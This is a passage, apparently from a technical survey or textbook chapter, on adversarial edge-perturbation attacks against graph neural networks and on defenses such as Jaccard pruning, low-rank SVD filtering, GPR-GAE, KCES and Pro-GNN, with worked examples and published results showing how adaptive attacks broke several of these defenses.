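The attack adapts to any defense automatically because it uses only the model's output. The number of model runs it needs grows with the budget, the number of nodes and the target's degree. In a graph of 2,485 nodes, a target with three links has about 9,900 candidate edges at the first step, so a budget of three changes takes about 30,000 runs or more. In the experiments of Mujkanovic and colleagues, this was usually the strongest attack on single nodes, ahead of PGD and Nettack. It can still miss pairs of changes that are harmful only together, because it chooses one edge at a time.

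### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

Accuracy changes in jumps, so gradient attacks need a smooth substitute. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is also the loss used to train the model. For one node it is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it is a poor attack objective when one budget of edge changes has to cover many nodes. Lowering the true-class probability of an already misclassified node from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the loss by 2.30 but doesn't add a misclassification. With two classes, lowering that probability from 0.51 to 0.49 makes the model misclassify the node but raises the loss by only 0.04. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy therefore keeps using its budget on nodes that are already misclassified.

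Geisler and colleagues proposed the tanh-margin loss instead:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{i \in T} \tanh\left(\max_{c \neq y_i} z_{i,c} - z_{i,y_i}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the set of nodes under attack, $y_i$ is the correct class of node $i$, and $z_{i,c}$ is the model's raw score for class $c$ before it converts the scores to probabilities. The expression in parentheses is the node's margin with the sign reversed, so it is positive when the model misclassifies the node. The tanh function is steep near zero and almost flat far from it, so a change in margin affects the loss most when the node is near the decision boundary. The table compares the two losses for one node and two classes.

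| Probability of the correct class | Rise in cross-entropy | Rise in tanh margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.001 (already lost) | 2.30 | 0.0002 |
| 0.51 to 0.49 (flips) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 to 0.90 (still safe) | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Geisler and colleagues ran PGD on a GCN with a budget of 10 percent of Cora ML's edges. The attack reduced accuracy from 82.7 percent to 72.0 percent with a cross-entropy loss, and to 66.2 percent with a tanh margin loss. Using cross-entropy instead of the tanh margin therefore made the drop in accuracy about a third smaller.

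A simpler fix is to ignore every node that the model already misclassifies. With a greedy attack, this reduced accuracy to 64.1 percent, compared with 73.6 percent for cross-entropy. With PGD, it was no better than cross-entropy because of the projection step. Once a node is misclassified, the edges responsible stop receiving any gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting $\mu$ from their values at every step. The values shrink until the model classifies the node correctly again, and the cycle repeats. The tanh margin avoids much of this because the loss keeps improving as a node moves a little past the boundary.

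Cross-entropy can also be a poor loss for attacking a single node, because it can be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and cross-entropy fails this test. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. It classifies the node correctly, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. If it instead gives the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.50, it misclassifies the node, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. For single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore designed the attack to lower the margin directly.

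The best loss still depends on the model. Geisler and colleagues also applied the changes they had computed on the GCN to a model with Soft Median, a defense that replaces the average over neighbors with something closer to a median. The changes computed with cross-entropy did slightly more damage, leaving 74.5 percent accuracy, compared with 75.8 percent for the tanh margin. Trying several losses adds little to the total work.

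### EvA: searching without gradients

Even with a good loss, the gradient describes only tiny changes to an edge, and real changes are larger. In the first section's example, adding a false neighbor that already had three links moved the score of paper $v$ from $+0.250$ to $+0.024$, which left the classification correct. The gradient at the start is $-0.281$, so a straight-line estimate wrongly predicts a score of $-0.031$ and a successful attack. The gradient also treats each edge separately, although two flips together can have the opposite effect to each one alone.

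Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, dispensed with gradients and used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate attacks and repeatedly combines the best of them. They numbered all the pairs of nodes and wrote each candidate as a list of $\Delta$ pairs to flip. Every candidate therefore respects the budget automatically, and memory grows with the budget and not with the size of the adjacency matrix. With their usual settings, the search runs as follows:

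1. Draw 1,024 random candidates in which every flip touches at least one node under attack.
2. Run the model on each altered graph. The fitness of a candidate is simply the model's accuracy, and lower is better.
3. Keep the best candidates. Choose parents for new ones by comparing two at random and taking the better, then splice the parents' lists together at 30 random points.
4. Mutate the new candidates by replacing each pair, with a probability of 1 percent, by a new random one. At least one end of the new pair must be a node under attack that the model still classifies correctly.
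5. Repeat from step 2 for 500 rounds.

The choice of fitness function mattered most. On Cora ML with a 5 percent budget, a basic genetic search left a GCN with 78.9 percent accuracy. Improving the mutation alone reduced this to 72.5 percent, while changing only the fitness function, to accuracy, reduced it to 54.0 percent. Both changes together reduced it to 53.0 percent.

In experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about a further 11 percent on average compared with the best earlier attack. The table shows the accuracy of an undefended GCN on Cora ML after each attack, down from 81.1 percent. The budget is a share of the edges that touch the test nodes. In the last two columns, the number of edges changed at each node is also limited to half the node's degree.

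| Budget | PR-BCD | EvA | LR-BCD, local limit | EvA, local limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 | 71.1 | 60.2 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 | 64.4 | 56.1 |

EvA also reduced the accuracy of defended models. With a 10 percent budget, a GCN trained on graphs attacked by PR-BCD kept 64.1 percent accuracy under PR-BCD but only 49.1 percent under EvA, so testing it with PR-BCD alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by 15 points. The training still helped, since the undefended GCN kept only 42.0 percent under EvA. EvA did clearly more damage to Soft Median than PR-BCD did, but it needed a budget of at least 20 percent to push Soft Median below the MLP baseline, compared with 5 percent for many other models.

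Because the fitness can be any number the tester can compute, Akhondzadeh and colleagues also attacked certificates, which guarantee that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. The certification method they attacked classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and certifies a node if a large enough share of the results agree. Their fitness was the share of nodes with a certificate. On Cora ML, changing 5 percent of edges reduced the share of nodes that were both correctly classified and certified to below the MLP's accuracy. The model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so checking it on labeled nodes would not have exposed the attack. This result is consistent with the guarantee, which covers a small number of changes to whatever graph the model receives. The attacker had altered that graph beforehand, and fewer predictions on it qualified for a certificate.

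EvA's main drawback is how many times it has to run the model. With 1,024 candidates and 500 rounds, it needs 512,000 forward passes, compared with 600 rounds of forward and backward passes for PR-BCD. Combining many candidates into one large graph makes this faster, and on Pubmed EvA matched PR-BCD in under a minute. With more time or memory, EvA kept improving, while PR-BCD barely did. This many passes is practical for a tester with a copy of the model, but probably not for an outsider who has to query someone else's system half a million times.

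PR-BCD beat EvA on single nodes with a budget of one edge, where there are no combinations to search. It was also slightly stronger on the arXiv graph with a 1 percent budget, where it reduced accuracy to 66.3 percent and plain EvA reduced it to 66.9. EvA did much better there, reducing accuracy to 61.1 percent, but only after Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the target nodes into groups and attacked the groups one after another. Splitting the targets also made PR-BCD considerably stronger.

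Accuracies that researchers measured with gradient attacks alone, including carefully adapted ones, are likely too high. At a 5 percent budget, EvA lowered the accuracy of an undefended GCN by over 13 points more than the best gradient attack did, even though that model has no hidden gradients and no filter to work around. The effect on comparisons between models is less clear, because EvA also lowers the accuracy of the baseline. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested only Soft Median among the seven defenses in Mujkanovic and colleagues' study, so the ranking of the other six under EvA remains unknown.

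For an evasion test, it makes sense to run both a tuned gradient attack and EvA on the complete defense and include both results in the envelope. EvA is harder to use for poisoning because every candidate would need its own training run, which at its usual settings would mean half a million runs. Metattack and Meta-PGD are therefore still the practical choice for poisoning.

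## Cleaning the graph before training: Jaccard pruning and low-rank approximation

A filter in front of the model is the easiest defense to add, because the GCN itself stays the same. The filter removes or weakens links that look false. The two best-known filters came from studying the links that Nettack adds. Jaccard pruning deletes links between papers that have no words in common, while low-rank approximation keeps only the broad pattern of the links. Both did well against Nettack but failed against attackers who knew about them.

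### Jaccard pruning

Wu and colleagues got the idea for their filter from an experiment with learned edge weights. After they attacked one node of Cora ML with Nettack, the GCN misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. When they let the GCN learn a weight for every edge during training, it classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Training had given low weights to most of the links between papers that shared little vocabulary. They reasoned that a fixed rule could have the same effect without extra parameters.

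The rule uses the Jaccard similarity of two papers $u$ and $v$:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}.$$

Here $M_{11}$ is the number of words that appear in both papers, $M_{10}$ is the number that appear only in the first, and $M_{01}$ is the number that appear only in the second. Words that appear in neither don't count. Before training, the filter deletes every edge with a similarity of zero.

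Suppose paper $u$ contains the words *graph*, *node*, *network* and *attack*, and paper $v$ contains *graph*, *network* and *theorem*. They share two of their five distinct words, so $J_{uv} = 0.4$ and the link stays. A biology paper $w$ with only the words *protein* and *enzyme* has a similarity of zero to $u$, so the filter deletes any link between them. If $w$ also contained the word *network*, the similarity would be $1/6$ and the link would stay.

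A higher threshold would remove more false links, but it would soon start removing true ones too. In the attack on node 200 described earlier, Nettack cut a true citation because the two papers were relatively similar, yet their similarity was only 0.113. A threshold of 0.12 would have deleted that citation even without an attack.

For their main test, Wu and colleagues picked 40 target nodes, attacked each one in four ways, and retrained the GCN on the altered graph. FGSM and JSMA are gradient attacks borrowed from image classification, and IG-JSMA is Wu and colleagues' improved version of JSMA. The table gives the percentage of targets that the GCN still classified correctly.

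| Attack | Cora ML, no filter | Cora ML, filter | Citeseer, no filter | Citeseer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 82.5 |
| JSMA | 0 | 77.5 | 5.0 | 77.5 |
| Nettack | 2.5 | 60.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 75.0 | 2.5 | 80.0 |

The filter barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 80.9 to 80.7 percent on Cora ML and from 69.5 to 69.6 percent on Citeseer. These figures exclude some runs with unusually low accuracy. The filter added less than eight seconds to training.

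Wu and colleagues took the similar results across four attacks as a sign that the defense does not depend on the attack. That inference is weak because all four attacks targeted a GCN without the filter, so linking dissimilar papers helped each attack and carried no penalty.

### How an attacker gets past the word filter

An attacker who knows the rule adds only edges between papers that share a word. Mujkanovic and colleagues built this attack in about half an hour. Gradient attacks such as PGD needed no changes, because a deleted edge has zero gradient and the search skips it. For Nettack and the greedy brute-force attack, they removed pairs that share no word from the list of candidates.

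A rough calculation suggests that this restricts the attacker very little. Suppose each paper contained 18 of the 1,433 vocabulary words, chosen at random. About one pair of papers in five would then share at least one word. A graph of 2,485 nodes would have over 600,000 such pairs, while a budget of 5 percent allows only 253 changes. The words in real papers aren't random, and common words make overlaps even more frequent.

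Adversarial edges do damage by linking nodes of different classes, which the Jaccard filter does not test for. Although the attacker had to choose pairs of nodes with some shared vocabulary, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the edges in their adaptive attacks joined different classes about as often as the edges in attacks on an undefended GCN.

The same thing happened on the much larger arXiv citation graph. Its nodes have continuous features instead of word lists, so Mujkanovic and colleagues built an equivalent filter from cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two feature vectors. The filter gave some protection against attacks computed on a plain GCN. When they ran PR-BCD directly on the filtered model, the model did slightly worse than the GCN with no defense. They used a single random seed, so the small gap means little, but the filter was clearly no longer protecting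 the model.

Jaccard pruning also has limits that don't depend on the attacker's skill. It can't work on a graph without node features, such as the network of political blogs that many studies use. It assumes homophily too, and *GARNET* notes that defenses built on this assumption perform rather poorly on heterophilous graphs.

### Low-rank approximation

A filter can also ignore the words and look for false links in the adjacency matrix itself. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, did this with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

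$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Each term $u_k v_k^\top$ is a matrix of rank one, and its singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how much it contributes. The terms with large singular values tend to describe broad structure, such as hubs and dense groups. The many small ones fill in the details. The defense keeps the $r$ largest terms and discards the rest:

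$$A_r = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

No other matrix of rank $r$ is closer to $A$ in total squared difference. The GCN then trains on $A_r$ instead of $A$. This combination is known as SVD-GCN. The original design also applies the same approximation to the features.

The idea for low-rank approximation came from comparing the graph's singular values before and after Nettack. The large ones barely moved, and the differences were mainly among the small ones. Entezari and colleagues explained this by the size of the attack. Nettack's changes all meet at the target, so on their own they form a star, and a star with $m$ edges has a largest singular value of $\sqrt{m}$. Nettack's budget is the target's degree $d$ plus two, which gives a value of $\sqrt{d+2}$. They argued that truncation removes the attack if this value is smaller than $\sigma_r$, the smallest singular value kept.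 For a target with 14 links, the attack has a singular value of 4, so any rank with $\sigma_r > 4$ should be safe. They fitted a power law to the degrees and estimated that at rank 10 fewer than 0.4 percent of nodes had too many links for this to work.

This argument is incomplete because it compares the singular values of the attack alone with those of the clean graph alone, but the filter decomposes their sum. False edges that line up with one of the graph's large patterns become part of that pattern, even if their own singular values are small.

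Entezari and colleagues tried ranks of 5, 10, 15 and 50 and got the best results with 10. They used direct Nettack attacks that changed both words and edges, and retrained the model after each one. They also tested their own attack, LowBlow, which they designed to get through the filter. The table gives the percentage of target nodes classified correctly.

| | Citeseer | Cora ML | Political blogs |
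|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| GCN, Nettack | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Rank 10, clean graph | 80 | 76 | 84 |
| Rank 10, Nettack | 64 | 59 | 62 |
| Rank 10, LowBlow | 31 | 35 | 38 |

Low-rank approximation lowered accuracy on clean graphs by three to six points, more than Jaccard pruning did, but it protected more than half of the targets from Nettack.

### The authors' own adaptive test

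The paper that proposed the low-rank defense also introduced LowBlow, an attack meant to break it. This deserves credit, because almost nobody else who proposed a graph defense at the time tried to break their own. LowBlow starts from the matrix of changes that Nettack makes. It replaces some of the largest singular values and vectors of that matrix with the corresponding ones from the clean graph, then adds the result to the clean graph. This moves the attack into the part of the spectrum that the low-rank approximation keeps, and it roughly halved the share of targets that the defense saved.

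Entezari and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the defense was sound, because LowBlow is noticeable. It changed the number of links at the best-connected nodes, and the altered graph failed a statistical test for having the same degree distribution as the original. When they kept only the changes that passed the test, the attack again mainly affected the small singular values, and the filter could remove it. They inferred that any unnoticeable attack must mainly affect the small singular values.

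This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. They describe the test as strict enough to reject 95 percent of pairs that do come from the same distribution, so failing it is weak evidence of a difference. They also restricted only one attack, in one way, which can't establish what every unnoticeable attack must look like. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that a defender who receives a poisoned graph has no clean copy to compare it with. They add that LowBlow does not produce a valid graph, because it spreads fractional changes over the whole matrix instead of flipping edges. Even though it broke the usual rules for an attacker, LowBlow was far weaker than the attack that came two years later.

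### Scoring how much of an edge survives

Ordinary attacks on SVD-GCN waste their budget on edges that the truncation mostly erases. A gradient attack on the complete defense also does badly, because small changes to the graph can alter the singular vectors greatly, making the gradient unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues got around both problems by estimating in advance how much of each possible edge would survive the truncation.

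The estimate uses eigenvectors, and the singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Mujkanovic and colleagues treat the two kinds of value as interchangeable and describe the adjacency matrix as positive semi-definite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. This is wrong for a graph that has edges but no self-loops. Its adjacency matrix has only zeros on the diagonal, and a matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, so at least one eigenvalue must be negative. The method still works if the tester picks the $r$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, but code that sorts the eigenvalues from highest to lowest would pick the wrong ones.

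With those unit eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_r$, the attack computes

$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}.$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the directions that the filter keeps. Its diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change at node $i$ the projection preserves. For an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, $W_{ij}$ is the average of $P_{ii}$ and $P_{jj}$.

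Take a hub linked to four leaves, plus a sixth node with no links, and a filter of rank 2. The eigenvalues are 2, −2 and four zeros, so the filter keeps the eigenvectors for 2 and −2. Both have an entry of $1/\sqrt{2}$ at the hub, entries of size $1/(2\sqrt{2})$ at the leaves, and zero at the isolated node. Squaring and adding these gives

$$P_{\text{hub}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1, \qquad P_{\text{leaf}} = \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac14, \qquad P_{\text{isolated}} = 0.$$

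An edge from the isolated node to the hub therefore scores $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$, and one to a leaf scores $(0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125$. The graph is small enough that we can add each edge, redo the decomposition and read off its actual weight.

| Added edge | Score $W$ | Weight after the rank-2 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated node to hub | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Leaf to leaf | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Isolated node to leaf | 0.125 | 0.36 |

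The scores are too low, but they rank the edges correctly, and the attack depends mostly on the ranking. The filter fully preserves the edge to the hub, because a star with five leaves has the same kind of pattern as a star with four. The original safety argument wrongly predicts that the filter will remove this edge, since a single added edge has a singular value of 1 and $\sigma_2$ is 2 in the clean graph.

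During the search, the attack replaces the filter with an approximation that has a stable gradient:

$$(A + \delta A)_r \approx A_r + \delta A \circ W.$$

Here $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The clean part $A_r$ stays fixed, so the attack doesn't need to differentiate the decomposition. Mujkanovic and colleagues used the same weights in other attacks by adding $\log W_{ij}$ to Nettack's score for each edge and making the brute-force search skip every edge with a weight below 0.2.

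### The collapse of SVD-GCN

The result on Cora ML was much worse than having no defense. Accuracy fell to 24 percent in the global poisoning test, with 2.5 percent of the edges changed, and to 9 percent in the global evasion test, with a budget of 5 percent. Mujkanovic and colleagues report the pair as "24%/9%", with poisoning first. Picking one of the seven classes at random would be right about 14 percent of the time, more often than the defended model was under evasion.

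Even FGA, which was weak against every other defense in the study, worked well here. The strongest attacks mostly linked nodes that already had many connections, as the star example suggests. Mujkanovic and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity to changes at hubs caused the collapse. The filter also spreads the effect of a change. In the example, linking the isolated node to one leaf also gives it a weight of about 0.28 to each of the other three leaves, even though it has no links to them.

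Mujkanovic and colleagues used a rank of 50, whereas Entezari and colleagues preferred 10 in the original work. A lower rank weakens most false edges further, so the exact figures would probably change. I would not expect it to make the defense work, because truncation removes links between the biggest hubs last.

The adaptive edges also changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on a plain GCN did. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that even some effective attacks on the undefended GCN altered the large values. Nettack's tendency to change the small values, which inspired the filter, therefore does not extend to harmful edges in general. This also weakens the case for Pro-GNN, which learns a low-rank graph during training.

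A low-rank approximation also has a nonzero entry for almost every pair of nodes. *GARNET* points out that this amounts to a complete graph, which limits the method's use on large graphs.

### GPR-GAE: learning to undo random damage

Later filters replace the fixed rule with something learned or derived from theory. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, trained a separate network, GPR-GAE, to repair graphs before an ordinary classifier sees them. The training needs no class labels:

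1. Take a clean graph and add random false edges, three for every two real ones.
2. Delete a random 20 percent of the edges, and give the rest random weights that differ by up to a factor of three.
3. Train the network to predict which of the real and false edges belonged to the clean graph.

The network evaluates each edge by combining eight descriptions of the neighborhood around each endpoint, reaching up to seven steps away. At test time, it replaces each edge's weight with its prediction, then repeats the process on the resulting graph up to five times.

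Lee and Park attacked this defense adaptively. The purifier outputs continuous weights, so gradients can pass through it, and they ran PR-BCD and its locally limited version, LR-BCD, with full knowledge of the model. The table gives accuracy on Cora under PR-BCD, with the budget as a share of the links at the test nodes. The last row is the strongest competitor, a more flexible GNN trained on attacked graphs.

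| Model | Clean | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 |

These are large gains, and the evidence for them is much better than the original evidence for either older filter. However, both attacks rely on gradients, which can vanish or explode when the purifier is run several times. A gradient-free search, such as EvA, would be a good check. The results also cover only evasion, where the defender has a clean graph to train the purifier on.

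Lee and Park tested the older filters only with attacks transferred from a plain GCN, arguing that gradients can't pass directly through a discrete filter. On Citeseer with a 25 percent budget, SVD-GCN kept 59.8 percent accuracy in this test, compared with 40.0 percent for the GCN. Those numbers alone would make SVD-GCN look like a useful defense, but an attack had already broken it three years earlier.

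### KCES: pruning the most influential edges

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, went back to deleting edges but chose them with a new score. Their method, KCES, first averages each node's features with those of its neighbors and scales the result to length one, giving a vector $\tilde{x}_i$. It then compares every pair of nodes and computes a complexity for the whole graph:

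$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^\top \tilde{x}_j \left(\pi - \arccos(\tilde{x}_i^\top \tilde{x}_j)\right)}{2\pi}, \qquad \text{GKC} = \frac{2\,\hat{y}^\top H^{-1} \hat{y}}{N}.$$

$N$ is the number of nodes, and $\hat{y}$ holds provisional labels from a clustering algorithm, so the filter doesn't need true labels. Roughly, the complexity is low when nodes with similar averaged features have similar labels. An edge's score is the absolute change in complexity after deleting it. KCES deletes the highest-scoring 10 to 90 percent of edges, with the exact percentage chosen on validation data.

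The theory behind the score gives no reason to think that deleting high-scoring edges helps. Jia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the test error after deleting an edge, but that bound rises with the edge's score. They acknowledge that the score measures influence rather than harm, and that a high-scoring edge in a clean graph may be good. The case for KCES therefore rests on experiments in which attacks raised the scores.

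Those experiments used standard poisoning attacks. The table gives accuracy before and after Metattack with a budget of 25 percent.

| Defense | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 83.7 | 53.1 | 85.7 | 46.1 |
| Jaccard pruning | 82.7 | 75.3 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Low-rank SVD | 78.2 | 61.9 | 84.5 | 82.8 |
| GPR-GAE | 84.5 | 56.2 | 85.1 | 48.3 |
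| KCES | 84.0 | 83.0 | 86.2 | 86.5 |

KCES performs best, but this test doesn't separate robust filters from fragile ones. Jaccard pruning loses only two points on Pubmed, and low-rank SVD loses less than two, although adaptive attacks had broken both defenses years earlier. GPR-GAE probably does badly because poisoning leaves it no clean graph to learn from, so it learns to restore the false edges along with the real ones.

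None of the attacks in the main experiments was designed to evade the KCES score. An adaptive attacker could modify the attack on Jaccard pruning to compute the KCES score of each candidate edge, discard those the filter would delete, and spend the budget on the most harmful of the rest. The attacker would have to recompute the scores as the graph changes. The attacker could also try to raise the scores of real edges, because KCES deletes a fixed share of the highest-scoring edges, and each real edge in that share makes room for a false one to stay.

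## Learning a cleaner graph during training: Pro-GNN and its successors

Jaccard pruning and low-rank approximation alter the graph once, before training, and never use the labels. A defender can instead learn the adjacency matrix during training, by giving every pair of nodes a weight and training these weights together with those of the GCN. If a false edge makes a labeled paper harder to classify, lowering the edge's weight reduces the training loss. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, point out that this works directly against the attacker, who chooses edges to raise the same loss.

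The labels alone can't determine a whole graph. The version of Cora that Jin and colleagues used has 2,485 nodes, which makes about 3.1 million possible edges, and only about 250 training labels. Their method, Pro-GNN (short for Property GNN), therefore adds assumptions about what clean graphs look like. They based these on how Metattack changes a graph. The attack raised the rank of the adjacency matrix, enlarged its singular values, and tended to link nodes with very different features. Deleting the false edges lowered the rank faster than deleting real ones. But Metattack wasn't designed to avoid these changes, so the assumptions have the same weak basis as the two older filters.

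### The five terms of the objective

Pro-GNN looks for a new matrix $S$ and GCN weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}(\theta, S) + \lVert A - S \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X) + \beta \lVert S \rVert_* + \alpha \lVert S \rVert_1,$$

where $S$ must be symmetric with entries between 0 and 1. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the importance of each term relative to the second.

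| Term | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| $\ell_{\text{train}}(\theta, S)$ | Errors on the labeled nodes when the GCN uses $S$ |
| $\lVert A - S \rVert_F^2$ | Squared distance from the graph the defender received |
| $\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X)$ | Links between nodes with different features |
| $\lVert S \rVert_*$ | The sum of the singular values, which favors low rank |
| $\lVert S \rVert_1$ | The sum of all entries, which favors few links |

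The third term, feature smoothness, is easier to read when written out:

$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} S_{ij} \left\lVert \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $x_i$ holds the features of node $i$, and $d_i$ is its degree in the learned graph. Suppose every paper contains 18 vocabulary words and has a degree of 4. If two linked papers share six words, 24 words appear in only one of them, and the squared difference is $24/4 = 6$. If they share none, it is $36/4 = 9$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, fixed degrees and no terms other than closeness and smoothness, the best weights for the two links are 0.70 and 0.55. Pro-GNN therefore weakens both links, the second more than the first, whereas Jaccard pruning would delete the second and leave the first unchanged.

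### One round of updates

The search starts with $S = A$ and random GCN weights, then alternates between the two:

1. Take a gradient step on $S$ to reduce the first three terms.
2. Compute the singular values of $S$, subtract a threshold from each, and set any that become negative to zero.
3. Subtract a second, separate threshold from the size of every entry of $S$, again stopping at zero.
4. Average $S$ with its transpose to make it symmetric, and clip its entries to between 0 and 1.
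5. Train the GCN on the new $S$ for a few steps.

Steps 2 and 3 use soft-thresholding because the last two terms of the objective have no gradient at zero. The thresholds are $\beta$ and $\alpha$, each multiplied by the learning rate. If the singular values are 5, 1 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, they become 4.5, 0.5 and 0. The low-rank filter in the previous section, with a rank of 2, would leave the first two unchanged. Soft-thresholding shrinks them too, which Jin and colleagues consider an advantage because Metattack enlarges the singular values. A second round of soft-thresholding alone would reduce the values to 4, 0 and 0, but the closeness term keeps pulling $S$ back toward the original graph.

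Changing the singular values also gives small weights to pairs of nodes that had no link, as low-rank approximation does. Step 3 removes many of these weights.

### Results on Cora

Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN against Metattack, a poisoning attack. The table gives accuracy on Cora, averaged over ten runs. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbor, and RGCN is a defense that represents nodes as probability distributions.

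| Edges changed | GCN | GAT | RGCN | Jaccard | Low-rank SVD | Pro-GNN without smoothness | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 71.5 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 69.8 | 66.8 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 59.6 | 59.9 | 59.3 | 65.7 | 58.9 | 68.8 | 73.3 |
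| 25% | 47.5 | 54.8 | 50.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 69.7 |

At the largest budget, with 25 percent of the edges changed, Pro-GNN lost 13 points of accuracy and the undefended GCN lost 36. Jin and colleagues also trained a GCN with every edge removed, effectively an MLP, as a baseline, and it reached 62.1 percent. The full version of Pro-GNN was the only model in the table that still beat this baseline at the largest budget.

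On Pubmed, Pro-GNN lost only half a point at the same budget, but this is weaker evidence of robustness. A GCN without edges was 84.1 percent accurate, compared with 87.2 percent for a GCN on the clean graph, so the edges added little accuracy for an attacker to remove. Jin and colleagues also used an approximate version of Metattack on Pubmed to save time and memory.

The feature smoothness term made no difference against small attacks on Cora but added 13 points against the largest one. When Jin and colleagues tried the terms one at a time, the low-rank term helped most.

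They also compared joint training with a two-stage version that first learns the graph and then trains a GCN on it.

| Edges changed | Two-stage | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| 15% | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| 25% | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Joint training was much better against the small attack and slightly worse against the large one. The two-stage version's score at 5 percent is strangely low, below both its own score at 15 percent and the undefended GCN's 76.6 percent. Settings that suited heavy damage may have removed too many real links from a lightly damaged graph. If so, better tuning might close much of the gap, and the case for learning the graph and the classifier together is weaker than it looks.

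The Pro-GNN paper tested local attacks by running Nettack on test nodes with more than ten links. With five changes per target on Citeseer, Pro-GNN beat the GCN by 23 points and the other defenses by at least 11. The test left out nodes with few links, which are more vulnerable.

### Time and memory

Pro-GNN stores a weight for every pair of nodes in a matrix $S$ and repeatedly decomposes the whole matrix. For Pubmed, one copy of $S$ takes about 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and training needs several matrices of that size. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pro-GNN ran out of memory on Pubmed with a 12-gigabyte graphics card and did not finish within the 24-hour limit per run on two graphs of shop products.

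Pro-GNN's heavy computation also slows down testing it against poisoning. Mujkanovic and colleagues could reproduce most of their experiments within a few hours, but warned that those with Pro-GNN would probably take several days on a graphics card.

### How the adaptive attack got through

A single insight was enough to break the low-rank filter, but breaking Pro-GNN took what Mujkanovic and colleagues describe as engineering and tinkering. They found that they needed all of the following changes together.

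They first used PGD to find harmful edges for a trained model, then poisoned the graph with those edges and trained Pro-GNN again. This worked only if the new training run used the same random seed. Presumably, different starting weights lead Pro-GNN to learn a different graph, so an edge kept in one run may lose its weight in another. An attacker can't count on knowing the seed. They therefore trained several auxiliary models on the clean graph with different seeds and picked one at random for each PGD step, so that the attack would keep edges that did damage across many versions of the defense. Athalye and colleagues had attacked randomized image defenses in much the same way.

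The next obstacle was the low-rank term, which accounts for most of the training time. Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out when they trained the auxiliary models, and the attack was just as strong. They also left it out of the unrolled training run in Meta-PGD because they could not differentiate it. They ran the final test on the complete defense. Jin and colleagues had found this term the most useful against Metattack, so it seems to suppress the edges that Metattack selects but do little against edges selected to attack Pro-GNN.

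PGD sometimes got stuck without finding a damaging graph, and restarting it from different random points helped. Meta-PGD stalled early unless it started from a graph that Meta-PGD had already made harmful to an ordinary GCN.

After these changes, Pro-GNN was no longer meaningfully more robust than a tuned GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues name only two of the seven defenses they tested as keeping some advantage, and Pro-GNN is not one of them.

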